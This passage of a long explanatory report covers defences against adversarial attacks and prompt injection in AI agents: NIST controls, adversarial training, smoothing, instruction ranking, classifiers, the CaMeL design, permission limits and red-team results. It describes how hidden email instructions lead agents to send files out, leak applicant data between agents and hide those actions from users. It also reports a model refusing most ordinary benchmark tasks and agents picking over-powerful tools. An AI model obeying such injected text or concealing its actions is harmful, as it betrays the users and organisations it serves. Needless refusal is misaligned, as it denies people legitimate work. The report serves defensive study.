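| SC-07(10), preventing exfiltration | Attacks that extract a model or information about its training data | Block attachments to addresses outside the organisation |
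| SI-04(02), automated monitoring | Model extraction; the guidance also mentions poisoning and evasion | Raise an alert when the agent opens an unrelated file after reading an outside email |
| SA-11(02), threat modelling and vulnerability analysis | Evasion and poisoning | Require the supplier to analyse and test for hidden instructions before delivery |

The case for least privilege is the strongest of the five because the control works even if the model obeys the hidden text. SP 800-53 applies it to users and to processes acting on their behalf, which describes the office agent well. NIST also mentions AI agents in its guidance on the control.

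Least privilege is harder to apply if the worker also wants the agent to send documents to clients, because the agent then needs the same permissions that the attacker wants to use. The organisation could restrict the addresses the agent can write to, ask a person to approve each attachment, or give the agent access to the shared drive only during tasks that require it. Each option limits the damage from an injection but makes the agent less convenient.

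Input validation is the weakest fit. SP 800-53 describes it in terms of properties such as character set, length and numerical range. A program can check whether a date is valid or a number is too large, but a malicious instruction can be a valid English sentence that passes such checks. Removing invisible text would stop the hidden instruction in the example email, but not the same instruction in visible text.

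NIST's outline has a similar problem in its guidance on detecting unauthorised commands, SI-03(08), which suggests checking inputs for system-level commands "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". This can work for database and operating-system commands, which follow fixed rules, but it works much less well for prompt injection, where the attacker can phrase a command in countless ways. David C's warning against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection applies here, although NIST wrote this guidance for predictive models and may take a different approach in the volume on agents.

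Automated monitoring and measures to prevent exfiltration can help when the other controls fail. A rule against external attachments does not depend on the model recognising the attack, but it would also have to stop the agent from copying a file's text into the body of a message. Monitoring depends on knowing what normal behaviour looks like. An office where the agent often opens files in response to outside emails would get many false alarms.

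### How voluntary guidance becomes binding

Federal agencies must use controls from SP 800-53. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act requires agencies to protect their information and systems, including systems that contractors operate for them. FIPS 200, a compulsory federal standard under that law, sets minimum security requirements and directs agencies to SP 800-53 for the controls that meet them.

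An agency first rates a system's impact as low, moderate or high, using another compulsory standard, FIPS 199. It then selects the corresponding baseline of controls, tailors it to the system and documents its choices. Assessors check whether the controls work, and a senior official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable before the system goes into operation.

Suppose a federal agency uses the office agent and rates it as moderate impact. Least privilege, automated monitoring and input validation are in the moderate baseline, so the agency has to apply them or justify leaving them out. Threat modelling by the developer and the enhancement against exfiltration are outside that baseline, so they apply only if the agency adds them. An overlay could prompt agencies to add such controls, but NIST says organisations tailor and apply the overlay's controls as needed. A final overlay would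 become compulsory only if an agency or a higher authority made it a rule.

The table shows how the main publications compare.

| Publication | Stage | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework and Generative AI Profile | Published; NIST is revising the framework | Organisations whose own rules or contracts require it |
| Reference work on adversarial machine learning | 2025 edition final; next edition in draft | Nobody by default, but rules, test reports and contracts can cite it |
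| Cybersecurity AI Profile | Preliminary draft in December 2025 | Nobody by default |
| SP 800-53 controls | Final | Federal agencies, for the controls that apply to each system; suppliers through contracts |
| Overlays for AI | Outline for predictive AI; no draft for agents | Nobody yet |

Even a compulsory control does not guarantee resistance to attack. An assessor can check least privilege by reading the agent's list of permissions and trying to send a file from its account. For input validation, the assessor can confirm that a filter exists, but would need to run a series of realistic attacks to find out how well it works. The baseline does not specify which attacks to use or how many may succeed. An agency could therefore meet its formal obligations with an agent that still obeys many hidden instructions, as long as the responsible official accepts the risk.

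A private company that uses the same agent for its own business has no general duty to follow SP 800-53. It may accept that duty by contract, for example when it operates a system for a federal agency. Federal buyers can also pass requirements on to suppliers through contract terms. A contract can make any of these publications binding, even a draft.

For a contract clause based on NIST guidance to be effective, the parties have to fill the gaps that NIST deliberately leaves. A clause that requires compliance with the AI Risk Management Framework does not oblige the supplier to run any particular test. A clause that cites SP 800-53 is more precise, but the parties still need to select the controls and fill in the blanks in them. If they require vulnerability analysis without mentioning prompt injection, the supplier could check an AI agent's software for known flaws without ever testing how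 the agent responds to a hostile email.

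## Which technical measures harden a system, and how do they work?

Article 15, the draft European standard and NIST's controls all leave the choice of defences largely to the supplier. A supplier of a predictive model can train it on attacks or use a procedure that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Neither method solves prompt injection, so developers of agents combine several layers of defence. Some make an attack less likely to succeed, and others limit what the model can do if one succeeds.

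### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its average error on labelled examples. In adversarial training, a simulated attacker alters each example first. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed this as a min-max problem:

choose *θ* to minimise the average, over all examples (*x*, *y*), of the maximum of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) over every *δ* in *S*.

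Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters, *x* for an input, *y* for its correct label and *L* for the model's error. *S* is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as changing each pixel's value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and *δ* is one such change. The maximum represents the attacker's search for the allowed change that causes the largest error, and the minimum represents the developer's search for parameters that keep even that error small.

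Nobody can calculate the maximum exactly for a large neural network, so the training program searches for it. It starts from a random allowed change and works out whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the error. It moves every pixel a small step in that direction, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. Then it trains the model on the altered image with the correct label. Training on images altered by a single large step, as in the attack by Goodfellow and colleagues, gave no protection against the repeated search when the allowed changes were large, because the network learned to handle only the narrow range of images that one step produces.

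On handwritten digits, a single-step attack cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. An adversarially trained network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues tried. Small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, which has ten categories, were harder. An ordinary network was 95.2% accurate on unaltered photographs. An adversarially trained network was 87.3% accurate on the same photographs and 45.8% accurate under the strongest attack.

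Bigger networks did better, while some small ones gave every image the same label. With seven search steps per image, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments, the method takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training. To train on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, *Generalist++* (2025) cut the search from ten steps to three.

Results have improved since 2017, but adversarial training still reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison labels 93.6% of unaltered photographs correctly and 75.3% under attack. The best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on unaltered photographs, where the robust model makes about 13 times as many mistakes. On ImageNet, the robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models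 of the same architecture. Papers on robust models rarely report this gap, so a buyer should ask for the accuracy of the same model without adversarial training.

Adversarial training protects only against the changes in *S*. A model trained against small pixel changes may still fail when someone rotates or shifts the picture. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes this weakness even in leading models. Larger models and more data help, but the same paper cites work on CIFAR-10 in which robustness levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images also fooled people. Adversarial training also proves nothing about a particular input, and a test that finds no successful attack may have missed one.

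### Randomised smoothing and its certificate

Randomised smoothing makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most frequent label. A developer can then prove that no change to the input below a certain size will alter that label.

Suppose the noise has standard deviation *σ*, the model gives a noisy copy the most likely label with probability *pA*, and it gives the runner-up with probability *pB*. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the system's label stays the same for every change smaller than the certified radius

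*R* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. With *σ* = 0.5, *pA* = 0.9 and *pB* = 0.1, the two positions are 1.28 and −1.28, so *R* is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

If an attacker moves an image by a distance *d*, the cloud of noisy copies also moves by *d*. When *d* is small, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, which limits how much the model's answers can differ between them. In the worst case, the probability of the top label falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − *d*/*σ*), where Φ converts a position back into a probability. At *d* = 0.64, the position is 1.28 − 1.28 = 0 and the probability is one half. At any shorter distance, the top label keeps its majority. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works inside, so it applies to any classifier.

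The radius measures the total change to the image, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value (on a scale from 0 to 1). A radius of 0.64 covers a change of 163 levels out of 255 to a single value, or about 5 levels to each of 1,000 values. If the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a typical 224 × 224 colour image, the radius allows less than half a level each. An attack that shifts every value by one level, which people cannot see, has a size of about 1.5, so the certificate does not cover it.

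More noise gives a larger certified radius but lower accuracy. On ImageNet, with *σ* = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' classifier labelled 67% of photographs correctly, and 49% were both correct and certified to a radius of at least 0.5. With *σ* = 0.5, it labelled 57% correctly, and 37% were both correct and certified to a radius of at least 1.

The exact values of *pA* and *pB* are unknown, so the system estimates them from samples. To certify an image, Cohen and colleagues used about 100,000 noisy copies, which took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time and left at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Predicting a label without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds.

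Recent work reduces the computation that smoothing needs by weakening its guarantee. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replaced most of the sampling with a faster substitute that they calibrated in advance. For a small radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, smoothing certified 70% of the images with 2,000 model runs per image, while the substitute certified 56% with 51 runs. The weaker guarantee holds only on average. Over many inputs, the system wrongly approves at most 5% whose label an attacker has changed, but those errors could be concentrated in one group of people, which is a serious drawback for a system that affects individual rights.

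Even a full certificate guarantees only that a label is stable, not that it is correct, as Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*. A model that gives every image the same label would earn a certificate for every image and be useless. An image that someone has already attacked can also have a certificate, which then applies to the wrong label. The guarantee usually doesn't cover rotations, and an attacker who can see the certificates learns where to look for weak points. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker may also be able to make the system abstain, which could put it out of service without producing a wrong label.

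Certificates also exist for text, but they cover limited changes, such as the insertion of a few tokens, and not an email whose author chose every word. An agent also produces a series of actions rather than one label, so its developers need other methods.

### Training a model to rank instructions

Language models do not separate instructions from data, so *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared them to an operating system that runs every program, even an untrusted one, with full privileges. It proposed training models to follow the more privileged source when instructions conflict. The developer's system prompt has the highest privilege, followed by the user's request and then text the model reads through its tools.

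For this training, developers write or generate conversations in which a less privileged instruction contradicts a more privileged one, and train the model to follow the more privileged one. The 2024 work did this with three levels on GPT-3.5. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the method to five levels and treats some violations as more severe than others. Model makers now train for such rankings deliberately, but ordinary training data also reinforces them, according to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), because its conversations mostly show models obeying the system prompt.

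A trained ranking works best against blunt attacks, such as an email that tells the agent to ignore its user. It is weaker when the attacker's text fits the task. If a worker asks the agent to send a customer whatever the customer asks for, a request in the customer's email does not conflict with the worker's instructions. The ranking also depends on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* describes attacks that imitate the format of privileged messages, and warns that the model gives text more influence once software labels it as privileged.

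This layer adds almost nothing to the cost of each request, but a company that builds on another firm's model usually cannot add it. It can also make a model so cautious that it refuses legitimate work. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 ordinary tasks in a prompt-injection benchmark, even with no attack present. They suspect the model associated the test environment with attacks, so the rate may be much lower in real offices.

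### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A classifier is a separate model that checks text and either allows or blocks it. Developers use classifiers against both jailbreaks and prompt injection, but the two tasks differ in difficulty.

For jailbreaks, the classifier looks for content the developer has forbidden. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) starts from a written list of harmful and permitted categories, generates artificial examples of each, and trains two classifiers on them. One checks what the user enters, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it, so the system can stop the answer partway through. When new attacks appear, the developer can update the list and retrain the classifiers without retraining the main model.

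Checking questions and answers separately leaves gaps. A user can split a forbidden question into harmless-looking fragments and have the model reassemble them, or ask for the answer in code words that look harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) therefore uses one classifier that checks each answer together with the question. In tests, human attackers found only one universal jailbreak (a technique that works on many forbidden questions) against this version, and finding it took 100 hours.

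To detect prompt injection, the classifier has to recognise attacks that may contain nothing forbidden. "Please send the contract to our accountant" is a normal sentence in an email, but it could be an attack, depending on who wrote it and who the accountant is. Some filters flag suspicious text, while others try to delete the instructions and keep the rest. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) accept that such filters make attacks harder, because the attack has to work on two models, but do not consider any filter a guarantee.

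A filter also stops some legitimate messages. If an office receives 1,000 genuine emails a day and the filter flags 1% of them, ten emails a day wait for someone to check them. A stricter setting catches more attacks but delays more genuine emails. Filtering each message also takes time and computing power.

### Marking untrusted text

A developer who cannot retrain the model can still label the text that the model should not obey. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes several ways to do this. Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the untrusted text, and the system prompt tells the model not to follow any instructions between them. Datamarking replaces every space in the text with a special symbol, which labels the passage throughout.

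Google tried a similar method for emails in its Gemini assistant. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the software inserted a marker every eight characters in the sender, subject and body. Gemini could still summarise the emails fairly well. The marking worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the attacker's trigger phrases, rather than by warning the model. Google's researchers expected it to work poorly in some languages.

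Marking requires fewer resources than most other layers. *RAISED* (2026) notes that delimiting needs neither retraining nor a second model. Prompt sandwiching, in which the software repeats the user's task after every piece of text from a tool, also needs neither, but it makes the input longer.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof about any marking that keeps different texts different. For every way a model could react to unmarked text, some possible model reacts the same way to the marked version. Marking is therefore secure only if the model ignores instructions in marked text, and no property of the marking can ensure that.

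### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

All the layers so far rely on a model to recognise or ignore an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues instead assume that the attacker's text will deceive any model that reads it. Their rule is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs that apply this rule to different degrees.

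| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a few fixed commands and never sees the results | Manipulate the request itself, to get a different permitted command |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any untrusted text | Change the details of a planned action, such as the body of an email |
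| Map-reduce | A separate, tool-less model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools but never sees the text; another reads the text but has no tools | Falsify what the reading model produces |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before anything reads the text | Change the data that passes through the program |
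| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the step that comes before the deletion |

The map-reduce design extends the earlier idea of giving the personnel agent's model one application at a time. Each copy of the model returns only a score, or fixed fields such as years of experience, and ordinary software ranks the candidates. A dishonest applicant therefore cannot lower a rival's score. If the recruiter wants written comparisons of the best candidates, a model that never sees the CVs can write a template with blanks for the software to fill in.

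The best-known version of the "code, then execute" design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. A planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes a short Python program. For "send today's schedule to my manager", the program would read the calendar, pass the entries to a second model for formatting, and then send the result to the manager's address. The second model sees the calendar entries but cannot use tools.

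A special interpreter runs the program and records where each piece of data came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these records against the organisation's policies, such as a ban on sending private data to anyone without permission to read it. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the resulting guarantee control-flow integrity. Text from outside can influence which planned branch the program takes, but it cannot add actions to the plan.

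The guarantee reduces the number of tasks completed, although measurements differ. CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 67% of tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, according to Tallam and Miller's *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025). *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks on the same benchmark but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a rival system, completed 59 but let a few attacks through. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL's software for the comparison, which may explain part of the difference. CaMeL is sensitive to such changes because its planning model needs the format of each tool's data in advance.

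Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on another benchmark, in which several agents work together on 112 industrial tasks. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. The drop seems to be smaller for models that are better at planning and programming.

The researchers also found that agents protected separately by CaMeL can still be attacked through the requests they send each other. In one test, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then asked a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the database, and the coordinating agent copied the summary, including that instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also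 emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. When the researchers passed instructions and data between agents through separate channels, no attack in their benchmark succeeded. A supplier that advertises "CaMeL-protected" agents should therefore explain what happens when one agent calls another.

CaMeL also assumes that the user's own request is trustworthy, so it does not protect against jailbreaks or users who paste in an attacker's text. It is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the design for such agents, using 1.88 times the usual number of tokens, or 6.57 times with an extra check of what is on the screen. Even with that check, an attack could succeed by altering an image's pixels.

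### Least privilege, task by task

Limiting a program to the permissions it needs is fairly simple in ordinary software, because the developer knows what the program does. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that this is harder with agents, because the same agent may book a flight in the morning and edit a contract in the afternoon, and the person giving it tasks may know nothing about security. Developers therefore often give an agent access to every tool all the time.

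Removing a tool is not the only way to reduce an agent's permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which a developer can set limits. For the office agent, these could be:

- which tools it can see at all (no payment tool)
- whether the current step needs the tool (no sending during a summary)
- what the tool may act on (this folder, that recipient)
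- how much data comes back to the model (an invoice number, not the whole file)
- what a helper agent may do (never more than its part of the task requires)

*Progent* (2025) uses a language model to set such limits for each task from the user's request. If the user asked for a summary of new mail, the model would permit reading the inbox and nothing more. Some tasks need further permissions partway through, so the model can revise the limits after it sees what a tool has returned. This makes the system more useful, but an attacker's text in the tool's output could influence the revised limits.

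Agents do not reliably limit themselves to the tools they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites tests of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary more than 30% of the time. Software that the model cannot override therefore has to enforce the limits.

Least privilege works even when the model follows an attacker's instructions, but it doesn't stop attacks that use permissions the task requires. If the limits are too narrow, the agent fails at legitimate work or keeps asking for more access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring wrongful refusals, the burden on users and delays, as well as the attacks prevented.

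### Asking a person first

In the last layer, a person approves sensitive actions. *Magentic-UI* (2025), an agent that browses the web and writes code, asks for approval before anything irreversible or potentially harmful, such as sending an email or making a purchase, but not before harmless steps such as an ordinary web search. A language model decides which actions need approval, and its instructions are to ask when in doubt.

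User approval can catch an attack that every other layer has missed, but only if the user reads and understands the request, which often doesn't happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents had damaged or exposed files. User approval played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files.

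Asking users for approval less often reduces fatigue but creates other risks. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut approval requests in its programming agent, Claude Code, by 84% by letting the agent act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer. The safety of those actions then depends on the sandbox. An "always allow" button also saves time, but it approves later actions that the user has not seen.

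Even an attentive person can approve the wrong action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action can be acceptable by itself and still complete a sequence the user has forbidden. Copying a personnel file to a project folder may look harmless if the approval request omits that an outside partner can read the folder. The paper recommends that an approval request restate what the user wanted, show the exact action and explain its overall effect.

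### The office agent with every layer in place

Suppose the office agent's supplier has installed all the layers. The worker asks for a summary of new mail, which includes the invoice email with its hidden instruction to send out a file.

Removing invisible text stops this version of the attack, but a classifier might miss the same instruction written as an ordinary visible sentence. The software then marks the email as untrusted. Because the model is trained to prioritize its user's instructions over any in the material it reads, it will probably ignore the sentence, but these layers can't guarantee that.

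The agent's design is a stronger defence. The planning model wrote the program before any model read the email, and the program only fetches the messages, has the tool-less model summarise them, and shows the summary. No step opens the shared drive or sends mail, so the file stays where it is even if the summarising model follows all of the attacker's instructions. The attacker can still falsify the summary, for example by inserting a false account number for the invoice. The software should also block web links and images in the summary, because they can leak data when the worker opens it.

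The same agent is harder to protect if the worker asks it to answer the email and provide what the sender wants. The plan now includes searching the files and writing to the sender, who is the attacker. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that hidden text could make the agent search for extra information and encode it in the reply with invisible characters. Least privilege can restrict the search to the invoice folder, and the software can strip invisible characters from the reply. A policy against sending any internal data to outsiders would stop the leak but also block legitimate replies.

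That leaves the worker to read the draft and decide whether the sender is entitled to everything in it. This is easy on a desktop computer but much harder if the agent reads the draft aloud over the phone. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also advise against letting the agent email the worker's colleagues without approval, because an attacker could use such an email to ask a colleague to approve something dangerous.

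### Better models or stricter limits

People disagree about which layers to rely on. Some expect better training to make attacks rare enough to accept, as people accept that spam filters miss some messages. Others think only limits on what the system can do give a guarantee.

Tests of recent models support the first view. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks on each of five models without CaMeL. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Training also leaves the agent free to do any task, whereas CaMeL can reduce the number of tasks it completes by a fifth or more. Some agents, such as those that operate a screen, are hard to confine.

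But the attacks in that benchmark were fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's score does not show immunity to adaptive attacks, which have succeeded against every leading model in large tests. Even a low success rate adds up over many attempts, as the earlier example of 100 hostile CVs showed. An attacker who finds wording that works can also reuse it, so the successes may come all at once.

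Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider it unlikely that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it and its defences depend on current language models. They note that adversarial examples in computer vision remain unsolved after more than a decade. They recommend building agents for specific applications, where the developer can restrict the possible actions without losing much. The resulting guarantee covers the agent's actions but not the truth of what it writes. It also depends on correct software and policies, and the experiment with the job applicants' data shows how it can fail when agents work together.

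Limiting a system's permissions is a stronger defence than training when a single successful attack would be serious and the task does not need the dangerous permission. An agent that summarises mail does not need to send files, and removing that ability is more dependable than any improvement in training. The strongest models lose less performance under CaMeL, which suggests that better models make strict designs more practical.

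Limits on a system's actions do not stop an applicant from inflating their own score with a hidden instruction. The employer therefore has to rely on the model, the filters and the recruiter, and needs to know how often they fail.

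## How is resistance to attack tested, and what do the results show?

Testers attack a system and usually measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. Many recent models have rates below 5% against attacks that researchers prepared in advance, but some of the same models fail on most tasks when attackers can adapt and keep trying.

### What a test has to specify

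*AutoPI* (2026), which presents a tool for generating prompt injections, describes the usual test case as a pair of tasks. The user task is the agent's legitimate work. The injection task is the attacker's goal, and it comes with a check that decides whether the agent carried it out. A complete test also specifies what the attacker can see and how often they may try. For the office agent, it might look like this:

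| Part of the test | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Summarise the new mail |
| Attacker's goal | Make the agent send a certain file to an outside address |
| Attacker's access | Can send emails to the worker and knows which model the agent uses, but cannot see what the agent does |
| Number of attempts | 100 emails |
| Success criterion | The file leaves the office and the summary does not mention it |

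Each choice in a test's design can change the score, including the choice of the attacker's goal. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for agents that read web content, attackers who only wanted to influence the agent's answer succeeded on 40.57% of tasks against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, while attackers who wanted the agent to change something in an application succeeded on 7.90%. The owner of an agent that makes bookings would learn very little about the risk of a false booking from a combined figure.

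Attack success also depends on how much the attacker knows about the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested MELON, a defence that runs the model twice and compares its actions. Their attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked.

Either a fixed rule or another language model can decide whether an attack succeeded. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering several families of models, the attack success rate was 19.6% when a model judged the results and 15.4% under a rule-based check. Nasr and colleagues warn that a model acting as judge can itself be fooled, and they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

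An attack can fail for reasons other than the agent's resistance. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) cautions against reading a small open model's low attack success rates as robustness, because the model sometimes produced output in the wrong format and so rarely made the request that counted as a success. An attack can also disrupt an agent's ordinary work without reaching its goal, and an attack success rate does not capture that damage. In *INFUSE*, one open model completed 72.5% of its ordinary tasks without an attack and 62.9% with one, as scored by a model judge.

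### How attempts add up

Suppose a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, and if the attempts are independent, *k* of them all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If *p* is 1%, the attacker has a 10% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts, 63% in 100 (as with the hostile CVs earlier) and more than 99% in 500. Reducing *p* to 0.1% lowers the chance in 100 attempts to about 10%, but an attacker who can send 1,000 emails still has a 63% chance.

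Real attempts are rarely independent, however. If an attacker sends an agent the same email 100 times, the agent may react in much the same way each time. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* estimated that ten independent attempts on its small model would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. When the attacker sent the same prompt each time, the estimate fell to 93.6%.

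Averages cause a similar error. If one office in 100 has an agent that obeys every hidden instruction, and the other 99 have agents that never do, the average attack success rate is 1% after one attempt on each office and still 1% after 100. CAISI found a milder version of this when it tried to make an agent carry out five malicious tasks. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have passed 99% after six. Some tasks succeeded far more often than others, which the average doesn't show.

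Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who sees why an attempt failed can improve the next one, which raises *p*. *BrowseSafe++* shows how far off the formula can be in either direction. The researchers tried one prepared attack on each of 1,024 tasks, then let an attacker revise it, for up to 64 attempts per task in total. The third column below applies the formula to the success rate of the prepared attacks.

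| Model | One prepared attack | Formula's estimate for 64 attempts | Measured with up to 64 adapted attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 92.87% |

The formula gives more than twice the measured rate for Claude Sonnet 5, probably because many of the tasks were hard to attack at all, and less than half the measured rate for GPT-5.5. The ranking also changes once attackers adapt. GPT-5.5 looks about four times as secure as Claude Sonnet 5 on prepared attacks, but adaptive attackers succeeded about twice as often against GPT-5.5 as against Claude Sonnet 5. A buyer who compared the two only on prepared attacks would have picked the one that did worse against a persistent attacker.

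To measure the effect of an attacker's persistence, a tester has to hold everything else constant. Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, did this with 21 scenarios in which a language model played the attacker and saw the agent's earlier responses. When they counted only the attacker's first turn, the success rate was between 0% and 1%, so a single-turn test would have made the agents look almost perfectly secure. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) also uses adaptive attacks and isolates single variables, with a method drawn from a study of 14 models.

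### From 11% to 81% in January 2025

CAISI's study, first published in January 2025, is an early example of how quickly attackers who adapt can overturn a good test result. The agent tested ran on the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model is now several generations old, so the figures do not describe current products.

CAISI tested the updated model on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. The model resisted the benchmark's existing attacks much better than its predecessor did, and the strongest attack succeeded only 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, then organised a red-teaming exercise against this model. They developed new attacks on a random sample of the office tasks and tested them on office tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

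The new attacks worked on the tasks that had been set aside, which showed that they did not depend on the wording of one request. They also worked in the benchmark's other three environments, which they were not designed for. An attacker could therefore develop an attack in a simulated office and have a fair chance of success in a real office they know little about.

CAISI also recommended reporting results for each malicious task separately, because success rates and consequences both vary by task. Its five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Two agents could have the same average attack success rate even if one mostly sent the harmless email and the other mostly leaked the files.

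### Adaptive attacks on twelve published defences

CAISI tested one model. Nasr and colleagues tested whether added defences would hold up better, using 12 that other developers had published, most with reported attack success rates near zero. The defences used special prompts, training on known attacks, filters, or checks meant to be hidden from the attacker.

In all their attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposed an input, scored the result and used the score to choose the next input. Depending on the defence, they used programs that calculated or searched for better inputs, a language model that learned from its successes, or people. More than 500 people attacked the defences in an online competition.

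Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Some agents marked trusted text or repeated the user's request. Prepared attacks had succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. Combining several filters did not stop the attacks, although Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

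On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the search program succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. An automated test can therefore miss attacks that people find. The comparison is between one program and many people, so it does not show that a single expert would beat the program.

These results have limits. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and sometimes a filter's confidence scores, because they were testing whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. They also used different benchmarks for different defences, so the 71% and 96% above can't be used to rank the products. The study is strong evidence against relying on a prompt, a filter or training alone, but it does not test designs such as CaMeL, because none of the 12 defences restricts an agent's permissions or sets its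 plan before it reads untrusted text.

### A public competition against 13 models

The largest of these tests was a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and several model makers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and attempted 271,588 attacks, of which 8,648 succeeded.

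The competition had 41 scenarios, though the overall model scores leave out four from a preliminary round. In each scenario, an agent did ordinary work, such as sorting emails or fixing code, and the participant controlled one piece of the material the agent read. The participant could see the conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action to trigger. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had performed the action, and a language model checked whether the agent's final answer concealed the action from the user.

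The concealment requirement noticeably lowers the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the other criteria, so its overall score was 8.5%. That was the highest of the 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.5%.

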